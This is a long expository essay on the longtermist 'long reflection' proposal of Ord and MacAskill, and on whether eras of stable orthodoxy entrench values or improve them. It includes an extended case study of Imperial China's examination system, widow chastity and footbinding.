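# Long eras of stable orthodoxy as evidence about whether unhurried time improves a society's values

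## The proposed period of reflection and the historical argument against it

The long reflection is a proposal in moral philosophy about what humanity should do once it has made itself safe from catastrophe. People would spend a stable period of centuries or more working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. Its best-known advocates are Toby Ord and William MacAskill, Oxford philosophers who helped start the effective altruism movement.

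One objection to the proposal comes from history. Imperial China, the medieval Latin Church and Tokugawa Japan each had long periods of stability and a learned class that argued about how to live, yet according to this objection, each largely kept its inherited values. If that reading is right, time and calm do not by themselves improve a society's values, and they may entrench the existing ones.

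### The case for waiting

MacAskill begins his case by observing that people in the past, even intelligent and morally serious ones, confidently held beliefs that almost everyone now finds abominable. His example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still accepted slavery because he believed some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably make equally serious moral mistakes without noticing. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early interviews in which MacAskill concluded that people should do more moral philosophy and keep humanity's options open in the meantime.

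Will MacAskill thinks that people with very different values could agree on a period of reflection even though they disagree about the best future. In a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, he described a world in which the risk of extinction is close to zero, humanity has far more technological power and knowledge, and perhaps ten billion people spend ten thousand years debating what is of value. Greater intelligence, a better understanding of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation look good on almost any moral view, so almost anyone has a reason to want them first. He would leave even the method of moral inquiry open. If the debate never ended in agreement, he thought a compromise might be enough, with part of civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to something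 like pure bliss.

The proposal depends on reflection moving people towards better values. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 conversation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility that moral progress is a random walk and the abolition of slavery was luck, in which case another thousand years of change might well undo it. MacAskill answered that moral change is not random in general, because one of the many forces acting on people's beliefs is what the best arguments support, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". The purpose of the long reflection, he said, is to let reason, empathy and debate guide a society's values before anyone takes a drastic step that might lock them in. He therefore assumes that a protected period could give good arguments a better chance, not that they usually win.

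### The order of the stages

Ord gave the proposal its fullest early treatment in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His strategy is for humanity to reach existential security first, then hold the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent tyranny. Existential security is the state in which the total of such risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Ord's explanation of why it matters that the risk stays low.

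If humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, which Ord counts as only a twentieth of the time our species has already survived. A ten-thousand-year reflection begun under those conditions would have about a 37 per cent chance of reaching its end (0.99 to the power of 100). If instead the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90 per cent, however many centuries passed. Security in Ord's sense therefore requires both surviving the present dangers and building lasting institutions and norms that keep pushing the risk down.

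That requirement is in tension with keeping options open, as Ord acknowledges. His guiding principle for the period is to minimise lock-in, a state in which a society's values stop changing for a very long time, perhaps permanently. But people would have to lock in the commitment to avoid catastrophe. He suggests making it very hard to overturn but not absolute, just as many constitutions are hard but not impossible to amend. Critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, object that nobody could remove nearly all existential risk without first making the irreversible decisions that the reflection is meant to consider.

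In an interview with Andy Fitch on the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord said he imagines the reflection as a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with different projects. Its questions would include how to govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should go on sharing certain qualities once they can alter their own bodies, and whether different civilisations would need a constitution to stop them from making war on one another. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would carry on. In *The Precipice*, Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, with intellectual projects running over several centuries and many fields. He does not ask everyone to wait for a final answer, only that people be confident about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each step that could fix a large part of the future.

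Ord sets a high standard for the debate. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, suggested that a worldwide debate about the future might simply look like politics, with its tribes and bad arguments. Ord agreed that current political discourse falls far short of what is needed. He said the debate would have to track the truth and reach a consensus that people could be expected to accept a thousand years later, rather than a settlement that reflects who happens to hold power when the fighting stops. If people could not resolve their disagreements, he would accept the best compromise they could reach.

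In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill asks for more cultural and intellectual diversity, fairly free migration between societies, and safeguards against any one culture growing strong enough to conquer the rest. Larks (2022) quotes these passages in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*. Migration matters to MacAskill as evidence, because people leaving one society for another is some sign that the second is better for those who moved.

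### How long, and why delay looks cheap

The proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands. Ord's guess is "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill, in his 2022 book, suggests many centuries before humanity spreads across the stars. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in its research agenda. In another 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested perhaps a million. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, lists most of these figures, along with the writer Wei Dai's phrase "thousands or millions of years".

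These numbers are based on how much time humanity has, not on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years and that the stars will burn for about a hundred trillion. Ten thousand years out of a billion is like seven hours out of an eighty-year life, and a million years out of a hundred trillion is like twenty-five seconds. He compares the choice to a young person's choice of career, which deserves at least a little thought before they commit to one path. Ord makes a similar point about travel to other galaxies. Ships would need millions of years to reach them, so a few more centuries of thought before departure would add very little to the journey.

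MacAskill accepts that, on a view that adds up the value of all the lives in the universe, every year that humanity delays settling other star systems loses value, and he says this consideration informs his thinking. But the loss is a tiny fraction of the total, whereas settling the galaxy on mistaken values could lose most of it. This strongly favours waiting, as long as waiting loses only time.

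### The long reflection as one kind of viatopia

MacAskill has since made the long reflection part of a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage that puts a society on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet say what that future would look like. The word means roughly "by way of this place". He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed final destination, and with a piecemeal approach that solves the most urgent problem and then the next. He calls the long reflection "one proposal for what viatopia would look like".

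The footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. In another footnote, MacAskill writes that superintelligent systems could do so much thinking so fast that the reflection might not need to take long in calendar time, and that he now considers it unwise to build great length into the concept.

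Some items on his provisional list of desirable features remain close to the earlier proposal. A viatopia would have very low catastrophic risk and keep a wide variety of futures possible. It would arrange collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and it would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

### The argument from history

An orthodoxy is a body of teaching that an authority marks as correct and backs with rewards or punishments. Suppose a kingdom appoints its judges and teachers by examination, and the examiners pass only candidates who write that the eldest son should inherit everything. Three generations later, every judge and teacher has written the approved answer, and families have arranged their land and marriages around the rule. Nobody has found a better argument for it, but it has become much harder to change because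 the people who could change it owe their posts to it. This is entrenchment, the process by which values become harder to change for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

Critics of the long reflection can point to whole civilisations that seem to have followed the same course as this kingdom. Larks mainly worries that a halt to growth and competition would make people worse at thinking, but he also remarks in passing that he knows of no great advance Japan made during its centuries of seclusion. The full argument from history has four premises and a conclusion.

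1. *In some eras a learned class had centuries of relative security in which to argue about how to live.* The usual candidates are China under its examination orthodoxy (1313 to 1905), the Latin Church from about 1050 to 1500, and Tokugawa Japan (1603 to 1868), which lasted between 265 and about 590 years and so match only the shortest reflections that anyone has proposed. The history of each era has to show how secure its scholars were and how freely they could argue.

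2. *Their central values at the end were largely the ones they began with.* Testing this takes the same three histories and, before them, an account of what it means for a society's values to improve or to become entrenched.

3. *Stability itself produced this result.* The test is to find out how an orthodoxy keeps itself in place, and whether calm set that process going or something else did, such as a ruler's wish for obedient officials.

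4. *A planned period of reflection would share the features responsible.* Here the question is how closely such a period would resemble the three eras.

5. *So people should expect a planned period of reflection to entrench values and not to improve them.* How firmly anyone can draw this conclusion depends on how much three historical cases, chosen because they seem to show the result, can support.

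The conclusion is about what to expect, so a defender of the argument can grant that scholars in all three eras disagreed bitterly, that some changed their minds, and that a planned period might turn out well. But the argument depends heavily on the claim that stability caused scholars to keep their inherited values. If Chinese or Japanese scholars kept them because a dynasty needed them to, a period of reflection without such a dynasty might go quite differently, even if it were just as calm.

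If the argument succeeds, it undermines the assumption that waiting takes nothing but time, though it doesn't affect the case for existential security. Ten thousand years may be a trivial share of the future, but a society that entrenches its values over those years has lost the options that the wait was supposed to preserve. This could happen without any single decision that people at the time would recognise as irreversible. In their interview, Koehler asked Ord about a related possibility, in which humanity survives and then makes the wrong choice about its future. Ord said that he would not call this an existential catastrophe, because his definition requires a moment at which humanity's potential is destroyed. He had in mind people who carry on along a bad path for millions of years and could turn back at any time, but never do.

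## What it means for a society's values to improve or to become entrenched

According to the argument from history, scholars in China, the Latin Church and Japan held largely the same values at the end of their long stable eras as at the start. Historians can check this by comparing early texts and laws with late ones. But the comparison alone cannot show that reflection failed. Keeping a value for centuries is a failure only if people should have given it up, or if they kept it for reasons unrelated to its merits.

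People who disagree about the nature of morality can still share a rough idea of improvement. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that a moral realist, who believes some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks, can speak of the correct moral view. An anti-realist, who denies this, can speak of the preferences a person would have after some ideal process of reflection. Nobody knows in advance what the correct view or those preferences would be, so a historian has to judge improvement by a more accessible standard.

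### Four things that can happen to an inherited value

In the kingdom described earlier, examiners pass only candidates who write that the eldest son should inherit everything. A visitor three centuries later might find any of four situations.

- *Kept unexamined.* Judges still apply the rule, and nobody has seriously put the case for dividing the land.
- *Kept after real examination.* Some judges argued for equal shares and kept their posts, but they lost the argument because their colleagues showed that divided farms left every child poor.
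- *Reinterpreted under the old words.* The wording of the law is the same, but courts now treat the eldest son as a trustee who owes his brothers and sisters a share of the income.
- *Replaced.* A new law divides the land equally.

Among rules that last, only those that nobody examined are clearly entrenched, and their survival is no evidence that they are right. Rules that people kept after real examination could be successes, since a long reflection that worked would presumably confirm some of what humanity already believes.

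Reinterpretation is harder to judge, partly because it is easy to miss. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, takes an example from the Acts of the Apostles. The first Christians sold their property and gave the proceeds to the apostles, and a couple who secretly held some back fell dead. Christians kept the story in their scripture, but Gwern knows of no Christian society that has made it a crime to keep one's wealth. Someone who compared only the scriptures of different periods would not notice this change.

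When a society replaces one of its values, that does not prove that reflection works, either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, one of its defining practices. In 1890, under intense pressure from the United States government, the Church's president announced a revelation prohibiting plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many people will think the new rule better, but it came from political pressure, which can just as easily move a society towards a worse rule.

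The hardest part is telling whether a society has really examined its values or only appeared to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others which found that people often look for arguments to defend what they already believe. If the original belief is wrong, more reasoning can entrench it further. Hugo Mercier, who studies argumentation, cites more hopeful evidence that people in small, well-run groups change their minds when they see that they cannot justify a decision to others who disagree. A large body of commentary is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of real examination. Better evidence would be that somebody defended the opposite conclusion without being ruined for it, and that such challenges sometimes won.

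### Judging by present-day values

The simplest measure of improvement is whether a society's values moved closer to what people now believe. The philosopher Dale Jamieson proposes starting from clear cases. He thinks any plausible measure must count as moral progress an end to slavery and war, less poverty and class privilege, wider freedom, more power for marginalised groups, and greater respect for animals and nature. Several rival moral theories can explain why these are good, so the list does not depend on any one of them. But Jamieson concedes that it may reflect the liberal culture of his time, and it makes any hierarchical or warrior society look backward.

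Moorhouse and MacAskill take this worry further by arguing that people today are products of the process that led to modern Western values, so it is hardly surprising that they prefer those values to earlier ones. A footnote in *Better Futures* illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them and marvels at their luck in standing in exactly the right place. Similarly, a scholar in 1700 could have looked back and seen history leading towards his own values.

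This objection weakens evidence from historical trends in particular. Michael Huemer, a moral realist, argues that torture, slavery, war and colonialism have declined so sharply and coherently that the best explanation is that liberal values are true. He must therefore rule out other causes of the decline, such as industrial wealth. But the case against slavery never depended on a trend. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, provisionally counts a situation as morally problematic when a person or group resents it. By that standard, enslaved people's objections to slavery were evidence that did not depend on modern opinion. This method can miss victims who cannot protest. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of chickens.

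Present-day values also make losses hard to see. Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* describes moral progress as the extension of concern to more and more beings. Gwern replies that the pattern looks convincing only because people leave out everyone who has dropped out of the circle, including gods, ancestors and the dead. Wealthy people once endowed perpetual masses or the chanting of sutras for their souls, whereas modern courts often set aside the wishes of the dead. Gwern also doubts that long imprisonment, often in solitary confinement, is much better than the measured physical punishments of the past. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that factory farming did not exist in 1900 but was killing over 70 billion land animals by 2025.

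One can answer that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them, which is a change in factual belief. C. S. Lewis made the same point about witches, arguing that people who no longer believe in them deserve no moral credit for not executing them. But if this reasoning shows that abandoning the gods was not moral decline, it also shows that ending witch trials was not moral progress, at least where disbelief was the cause.

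The point about the dead matters for all three eras because their societies devoted great effort to rites for the dead. A historian who assumes the dead have no claims on the living may see centuries of ancestral ritual as inertia, when the people performing it may have been fulfilling a duty they had carefully considered.

### Judging by the tradition's own standards

Another approach is to ask how well a society lived up to ideals it already professed. The American moral philosopher Michele Moody-Adams provides the theory behind it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), she holds that people can judge progress only relative to a particular moral concept or standard. They can say that a society has become freer on a given conception of freedom, but not that it has become better overall. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that progress in belief means understanding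 more deeply the concepts people already have. A society that has always praised justice might come to see, for example, that it owes justice to its slaves.

This lets historians ask about charity in the Latin Church, or humaneness in China, without applying a modern ideal. It also makes internal critics important evidence. If a scholar condemned a practice in his tradition's own terms and his colleagues answered him, they were examining their values. If officials dismissed him and nobody replied, the practice survived for some reason other than such examination.

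Philosophers disagree about how much one can fairly expect of such scholars. Moody-Adams denies that past societies went wrong because they lacked new moral ideas. She thinks people often choose not to know what they could and should know, which she calls affected ignorance. Thomas Nagel, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly disagrees. He thinks anyone who reasons well can see that absolute domination is wrong, whatever period they live in. But he thinks people in a feudal society could not have grasped the reasons for freedom of religion or expression, however well they argued, because those reasons depend on a modern understanding of the individual and the state.

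If Nagel is right, it is fairer to blame medieval scholars for accepting bondage than for accepting religious coercion. His view is also a problem for the long reflection, because it implies that people cannot reach some moral insights until their institutions change, however long and calmly they think.

A society can do well by this yardstick because it has no name for a particular wrong. Until American feminists developed the concept of sexual harassment in the 1970s, women who suffered it had no shared name for it, and so found it hard to show that it was a common injustice. Deepening an old concept may not be enough in such cases. The evidence from internal critics is also skewed. Censors and copyists decided which of their writings survived, and modern readers tend to notice the critics who sound modern, which brings back the bias this yardstick was supposed to avoid.

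### Judging by whether views responded to argument

The remaining yardstick is how people came to hold or change their values. It bears most directly on the long reflection, because that proposal depends on good arguments having some influence on a society's beliefs. In Kitcher's version, which sets a very high standard, a solution is justified if everyone affected by a practice would endorse it after discussing the practice with full information and mutual sympathy.

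Elizabeth Anderson, another pragmatist, expects less from discussion alone. She thinks people with unaccountable power are often blind to the wrongs they do, and that better arguments rarely make them see those wrongs. In her view, movements such as British abolitionism and the American civil rights campaign succeeded by unsettling norms until society had to reflect on them. If she is right, a calm era in which nobody could organise a protest may have lacked one of the main things that make people reconsider their values.

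No society has ever met Kitcher's standard, so the standard alone cannot show that stable eras did worse than turbulent ones. Responsiveness to argument also doesn't guarantee a good result, because careful people can reason their way to a false conclusion. Rules can improve without it, as when a government forces a church to adopt a better one.

It is also difficult to judge how well people responded to evidence when their idea of evidence differed from ours. Gwern discusses a dialogue by the Greek writer Plutarch about why the oracles had fallen silent. The speakers offer competing explanations, such as a shrinking population or the departure of the spirits who served the shrines. They repeatedly refute the idea that a temple flame burning less fuel proves the years are getting shorter. Yet all of them take the gods and oracles for granted. A learned class could go on like this for centuries,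 reasoning well in places without questioning such assumptions.

### Doctrine, law and common practice

A historian can reach different answers with the same yardstick, depending on what they measure. Moody-Adams separates progress in belief from progress in practice, which happens when people build their deeper understanding into conduct and institutions. For an orthodoxy, historians also need to distinguish doctrine, which an authority teaches, from law, which courts enforce, and from common practice, which is how people behave.

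A society's laws, practices and values can change separately. Rome's early legal code, the Twelve Tables, required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn. Imperial law seems later to have prohibited killing infants, but the Christian writer Tertullian claimed that no laws were easier to evade. He was replying to pagans who accused Christians of infanticide, so he had a motive to exaggerate. Even so, his complaint is a reason not to assume that behaviour changed when the law did. Practice can also change while values stay the same. Gwern suggests that the United States stopped executing traitors because no traitor could now expose it to invasion, and that it might start again under a real threat.

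Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs or practices usually change first. Moody-Adams describes practice as putting into effect moral insights that people have already gained, but Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes that order. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Julia Hermann argues that changes in belief and practice are deeply intertwined, and that changes in people's social, economic and epistemic conditions are the main cause of both. The Mormon case fits her view better, since the Church changed its rule under pressure and its members' disapproval came later. Footbinding fits neither view neatly. Kwame Anthony Appiah found that many Chinese people already thought it wrong long before it ended, and that feelings of collective shame and honour finally gave the campaign against it momentum.

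A historical comparison of doctrine alone will therefore probably exaggerate continuity. Orthodoxies exist to preserve doctrine, and learned people wrote far more about it than about how villagers treated their servants. Comparing only the beginning and end of an era can also mislead. Gwern describes judicial torture in parts of northern Europe as rising under Roman rule, giving way to juries and fines, returning with the revival of Roman law, and then disappearing. Depending on which two dates are compared, that record could look like steady improvement, steady decline or no change.

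### Questions for each era

One question about China, the Latin Church and Japan is who did the reflecting. In *Making Space for Justice*, a later book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Moody-Adams argues that philosophers' reflections "have no special authority in the pursuit of social justice" and that social movements are a source of moral guidance. A learned class might debate for centuries without hearing from the people its rules harmed.

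It also matters what those scholars could not question, whether because a ruler would punish them or because, like Plutarch's speakers, they never thought to ask. Knowing this helps distinguish a value that people examined and kept from one that only looks examined.

Another test of whether a society's values improved is how its doctrine, law and common practice changed on bondage, women's standing, religious coercion and cruelty. These four subjects reflect present-day concerns and leave out duties to the dead, the gods and most animals. But the people who suffered could object at the time, and critics could often appeal to ideals that their own tradition professed, so the test does not rest on modern opinion alone.

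Finally, how an era ended is evidence of whether its values were entrenched. If scholars argued their way out of the orthodoxy, they were able to examine their values, however slowly. If the orthodoxy lasted until a foreign power or a revolution removed it, the case for entrenchment is stronger, although either may have cut short a change that scholars had already begun.

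## Imperial China under the examination orthodoxy, 1313 to 1905

MacAskill uses China to show how a society can settle on one set of values and keep it. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares present-day society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets, and he thinks history has often followed this pattern. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of the book on Crooked Timber, calls this idea of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. If it is true of China, MacAskill has to explain why a planned period of reflection would not end in the same rigidity.

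### From many schools to one

In the centuries before 221 BC, the Zhou kings lost control of their territory and rival states fought over it. Thinkers travelled between the courts offering competing advice, and the period became known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. MacAskill notes that there were far fewer than a hundred schools, and that perhaps only the Confucians and the Mohists had students who worked systematically on a body of doctrine.

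The video series A Happier World describes the main rival schools of Chinese thought. Confucians taught self-improvement, respect for parents and obedience to rulers. They judged an act by the relationship between the people involved, so a son who beat his father did wrong but a father who beat his son did not. Mohists held that people should care about others as much as themselves and do whatever benefits the most people. Legalists thought people were selfish and needed heavy punishments and a strong state.

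In 221 BC, the state of Qin, whose rulers had followed Legalist advice, conquered the other states and founded a dynasty that lasted fifteen years. It tried to suppress competing teachings by burning books and executing scholars. MacAskill doubts the popular story that officials buried the scholars alive. He also thinks Sima Qian, a historian of the next dynasty who had reason to discredit the Qin, exaggerated how completely they wiped out Confucian thought.

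The early court of the Han dynasty that followed mixed Daoist, Legalist and Confucian ideas, and Confucians became dominant only later. According to a history from the first century BC, one Confucian had to fight a boar in a pigpen for insulting a Daoist classic in front of the empress dowager. The historian Liang Cai, whom MacAskill follows, found only six Confucians among the leading officials of Emperor Wu's half-century reign, although the usual account credits Wu with making Confucianism the state doctrine. Twelve reached such posts during Emperor Xuan's twenty-five-year reign, and Cai argues that they later invented a flourishing Confucian past to justify their success.

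According to the video, every dynasty from then until the fall of the Qing in 1912 embraced Confucianism. Much of the teaching changed under that name, so China is not as clear a case of two thousand years of lock-in as this suggests. Confucius himself had changed the meaning of old words. The historian Joseph Levenson, in *The Inception and Displacement of Confucianism*, gives the example of *junzi*, a term of feudal rank that Confucius used for a person of virtue and learning.

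Levenson also gives a reason for Confucianism's long success that has little to do with gradual improvement. He describes it as a middle way between its rivals. Daoists cared for the self and Mohists for everyone alike, while Confucians asked for graded love, strongest towards family. Legalists relied on force and Daoists distrusted government, while Confucians relied on education and example. He thinks this made their teaching especially suitable for a large bureaucratic empire. If he is right, Confucianism lasted partly because the kind of state it suited also lasted, and a change in the state could have undone it at any time.

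He is also wary of the idea that Confucian thought lost its vitality once it became dominant. Chinese critics adopted that view in the early twentieth century, under the influence of Social Darwinism and its belief that progress comes from struggle. Buddhists and Daoists had continued to challenge Confucians openly, and Legalist ideas persisted without a name or a following.

### How the examinations made one school the standard

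The argument from history is stronger for the later empire, when the state chose one version of Confucianism and tested people on it. This was Cheng-Zhu learning, based on the work of Cheng Yi (1033–1107) and Zhu Xi (1130–1200), which Korea's rulers later adopted too. Its followers held that everything has a principle, a pattern that makes it what it is and determines how it ought to be. They believed that people discover principle by studying the world and the classics, and live by it when they restrain selfish desire. They saw the ranks of father and son, husband and wife, and ruler and subject as part of this pattern.

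Cheng-Zhu learning began as an innovation, partly in response to Buddhism. In the 1190s the Song court banned it as "false learning", and the ban was still in force when Zhu Xi died. In 1313 the Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty, who had suspended the civil service examinations, decreed their return with Zhu Xi's commentaries as the standard.

The 1313 decree had little immediate effect. In *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900* (2014), the Princeton historian Benjamin Elman calls the new teaching orthodox "in name more than in practice" under the Yuan, who awarded only about 1,100 of the highest degrees, compared with over 25,000 under their successors, the Ming. He still treats the Yuan as a turning point because the Ming and then the Qing copied its model. But in practice the orthodoxy dates from about 1370, when the first Ming examinations replaced poetry with essays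 on the Confucian classics, so it lasted about 535 years rather than the 592 counted from the decree.

The Ming court then fixed the reading list by having its scholars compile official editions of the Five Classics and the Four Books, along with an anthology of writings on human nature, during the reign of the Yongle emperor (1402–1424). The Four Books were short texts, including the sayings of Confucius, that Zhu Xi had made the core of a moral education. *Printing Sishu daquan (Complete Annotations of the Four Books)* (Wang 2023) explains that the official edition strengthened the standing of Zhu Xi's commentaries, and that commercial printers kept the edition in circulation until the end of the Ming. According to the National Palace Museum's *Scholarly Orthodoxies*, early Ming scholars read little except the prescribed classics and discussed only the doctrines of Zhu Xi's school and its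 founders.

Candidates first sat local tests, which officials held every two years in the empire's 1,350 counties. Around 1500, about 1.5 million men took them. Some 75,000 went on to the examinations in the provincial capitals, held every three years under heavy guard. About 6,000 passed and travelled to Beijing for the last rounds, where the few who succeeded became palace graduates with the right to a post. The Ming dynasty averaged about ninety palace graduates a year. By 1850, the number of local candidates had tripled to 4.5 million, while the number of provincial candidates had only doubled.

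Yasheng Huang (2023), in *The Exam that Broke Society*, describes the examination system as pure memorisation, with boys starting drills at three to five years old and a canon of some 400,000 characters to master. Nearly every Ming chief minister had come through the examinations, so a boy who wanted power spent his youth learning the approved answers, at his family's expense. The state excluded all women, Buddhist and Daoist clergy, local government clerks and the hereditary groups it classed as "mean". Peasants, artisans and traders made up nine-tenths of the population, but in practice few peasants or artisans could afford the schooling for their sons.

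Elman is less sure that the examinations controlled what people thought. By late imperial times, examiners had too many papers to read them all carefully, and their final rankings were haphazard. He warns against seeing the decisions of these tired men as a coherent attempt to impose "mindless orthodoxy from above". Candidates wrote poetry throughout the centuries when the examinations excluded it. The vast majority of candidates failed and became doctors, teachers, printers, novelists and writers of legal complaints, and many of them wrote things no examiner would have approved.

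Little teaching took place in the state schools, but scholars could hold discussions in private academies. Elman counts between one and two thousand of these by the end of the Ming and over four thousand under the Qing. Some became centres of political dissent. Members of the Donglin Academy attacked corruption at the late Ming court and were persecuted when their enemies gained power.

Between them, Yasheng Huang and Elman describe a system that strictly prescribed what an ambitious man had to know but left him fairly free in how he used that knowledge. Still, everyone who governed had spent years memorising the same texts, and people judged conduct in the language of those texts. A scholar who disagreed with Zhu Xi usually had to claim that he understood Confucius better than Zhu Xi did.

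### Parents, children and widows

One value the learned class kept was the unequal treatment of superiors and inferiors within a family. Under the Ming and Qing law codes, a child who struck a parent faced beheading, while a parent who beat a disobedient child to death faced a hundred blows with a heavy stick. Judges set penalties for violence between other relatives by the degree of mourning that one owed the other. The principle was much older than Cheng-Zhu learning, but the inequality had widened since the seventh century, when the Tang code sentenced such a parent to a year and a half of penal servitude.

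The position of widows also worsened. Cheng Yi, asked whether a poor widow might remarry to avoid starvation, had answered that starving was a small matter and losing one's integrity a great one. Under the Song, a widow who remarried could usually take her dowry with her, but from the Yuan onwards the law made her leave it with her first husband's family. The state also honoured widows who refused to remarry. Elliott (1999), in *Manchu Widows and Ethnicity in Qing China*, traces these honours back to the Han, when emperors mostly rewarded filial sons and daughters. By the Ming, officials mainly honoured widows who stayed single or killed themselves. A widow's family could receive an imperial tablet and exemption from labour service, and under the Qing the state paid for a memorial arch.

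The number of women recognised for chastity grew enormously. The official history of the Song lists 55 chaste women, according to *The Cult of Chastity*. Elliott counts 15,436 honoured between 1653 and 1795 in the Eight Banners alone, the military organisation of the Manchus and their allies. The average rose from 37 a year up to 1735 to 207 a year over the following six decades. The historian Mark Elvin compared the system after 1845 to an "assembly line".

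These figures count awards, and an emperor can multiply awards without changing anyone's behaviour. Awards became easier to earn over the eighteenth century and lost prestige as a result. Poor families often could not afford to support a widow. Ethnic China's *The Real Situation of Women in the Qing Dynasty*, a popular account, reports that many widows, especially young ones, remarried despite the official campaign. But Elliott considers the spread of the chaste-widow ideal among Manchu women a real change in their values, because the Manchus had different customs before the conquest.

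Historians disagree about why the ideal of chaste widowhood spread. Elvin explains the campaign as an attempt to teach elite virtues to the poor. Susan Mann compares the Qing's Manchu rulers to the British in India, since both were foreigners who enforced what they took to be local tradition to look legitimate. Xue (2026), in *Chaste Widowhood*, identified population pressure as another possible cause. She combined family genealogies with cases from the Ming court's records and compared prefectures over time. A doubling of the population measure went with about 8 per cent more cases of chaste women, and the link was no stronger where the state had greater reach. A community short of land may have found it convenient to admire widows who had no more children. Her result is a correlation from the Ming, so it does not rule out Mann's account of the Qing.

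On any of these explanations, the ideal became stronger for reasons that had little to do with its merits. People took one part of an inherited value much further than their ancestors had, rather than simply keeping the value or replacing it, so none of the four outcomes in the example of the kingdom and its inheritance rule quite fits.

When a young woman's fiancé died, her community might admire her for refusing ever to marry, or for killing herself. The World of Chinese's *Widow Chastity in Ancient China* describes a woman surnamed Kang who hanged herself after her fiancé's death and whose family received an official award. Some scholars objected from within the tradition. The eighteenth-century classical scholar Wang Zhong, for example, argued that the ancient rites imposed no such duty on a woman who had not yet married. The practice also became less deadly, even as the ideal behind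 it spread. Qing officials put less emphasis on suicide than the Ming had, and preferred widows to live and look after their children and parents-in-law. Elliott found that Manchu widow suicide, which came from a separate Inner Asian tradition, declined in the eighteenth century.

### Footbinding: the argument that did not matter

Footbinding, the most notorious custom of the period, was never part of the examination curriculum, though people often blame it on Confucian doctrine. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) traces the first certain record of it to an eleventh-century poet's praise of a palace dancer. The custom spread from the court to the upper classes and then downwards. The historian Patricia Ebrey rejects the story that Zhu Xi imposed it on a southern province to keep women chaste.

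Footbinding began when a girl was about six to eight. Her mother or another woman bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage day and night until it was about four inches long. The pain lasted for years. Some girls developed gangrene, and perhaps one in ten died. By 1835 the custom affected between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese women, depending on the place.

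Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, wanted to know why a custom as harmful as footbinding lasted for about a thousand years and then largely disappeared in a generation. China's Manchu rulers, who did not bind their own daughters' feet, banned it in 1665 with frightening penalties, but the ban failed, as did another attempt in 1847. Influential scholars condemned the custom throughout the nineteenth century without any visible effect. In *Flowers in the Mirror*, a novel of the 1820s by Li Ruzhen, a male merchant visits a country ruled by women, who bind his feet.

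Mackie argues that footbinding was a convention sustained by the marriage market. Suppose a hundred families marry their children to one another, and all of them would prefer that nobody bound feet. If ninety-nine expect a respectable bride to have bound feet, a family that stops alone leaves its daughter with a bad marriage or none. So it keeps binding, which helps keep the other ninety-nine doing the same. A persuasive essay against footbinding doesn't change this, because parents may already agree with it and still fear for their daughters' marriages.

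If thirty families promise each other not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, their daughters can find husbands within the group. Once the group is large enough for its daughters to marry as well as anyone else's, outsiders gain by joining, and the custom can collapse quickly.

Missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society for their converts in 1874, borrowing the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Western women established a national society in 1895, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The societies explained the harm of footbinding in Chinese cultural terms and told people that foreigners disapproved of it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These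 figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since many women whose feet had been bound in the 1880s were still alive in 1919.

*Bound Feet, Young Hands* finds explanations of footbinding based on marriage and fashion inadequate. Stanford University Press's excerpt from Chapter One notes that outsiders rarely saw the work women and girls did at home, and asks whether changes in that work would better explain both the custom and its end. Both accounts can be partly right. A change in the value of girls' labour might have made families more willing to take a pledge against footbinding.

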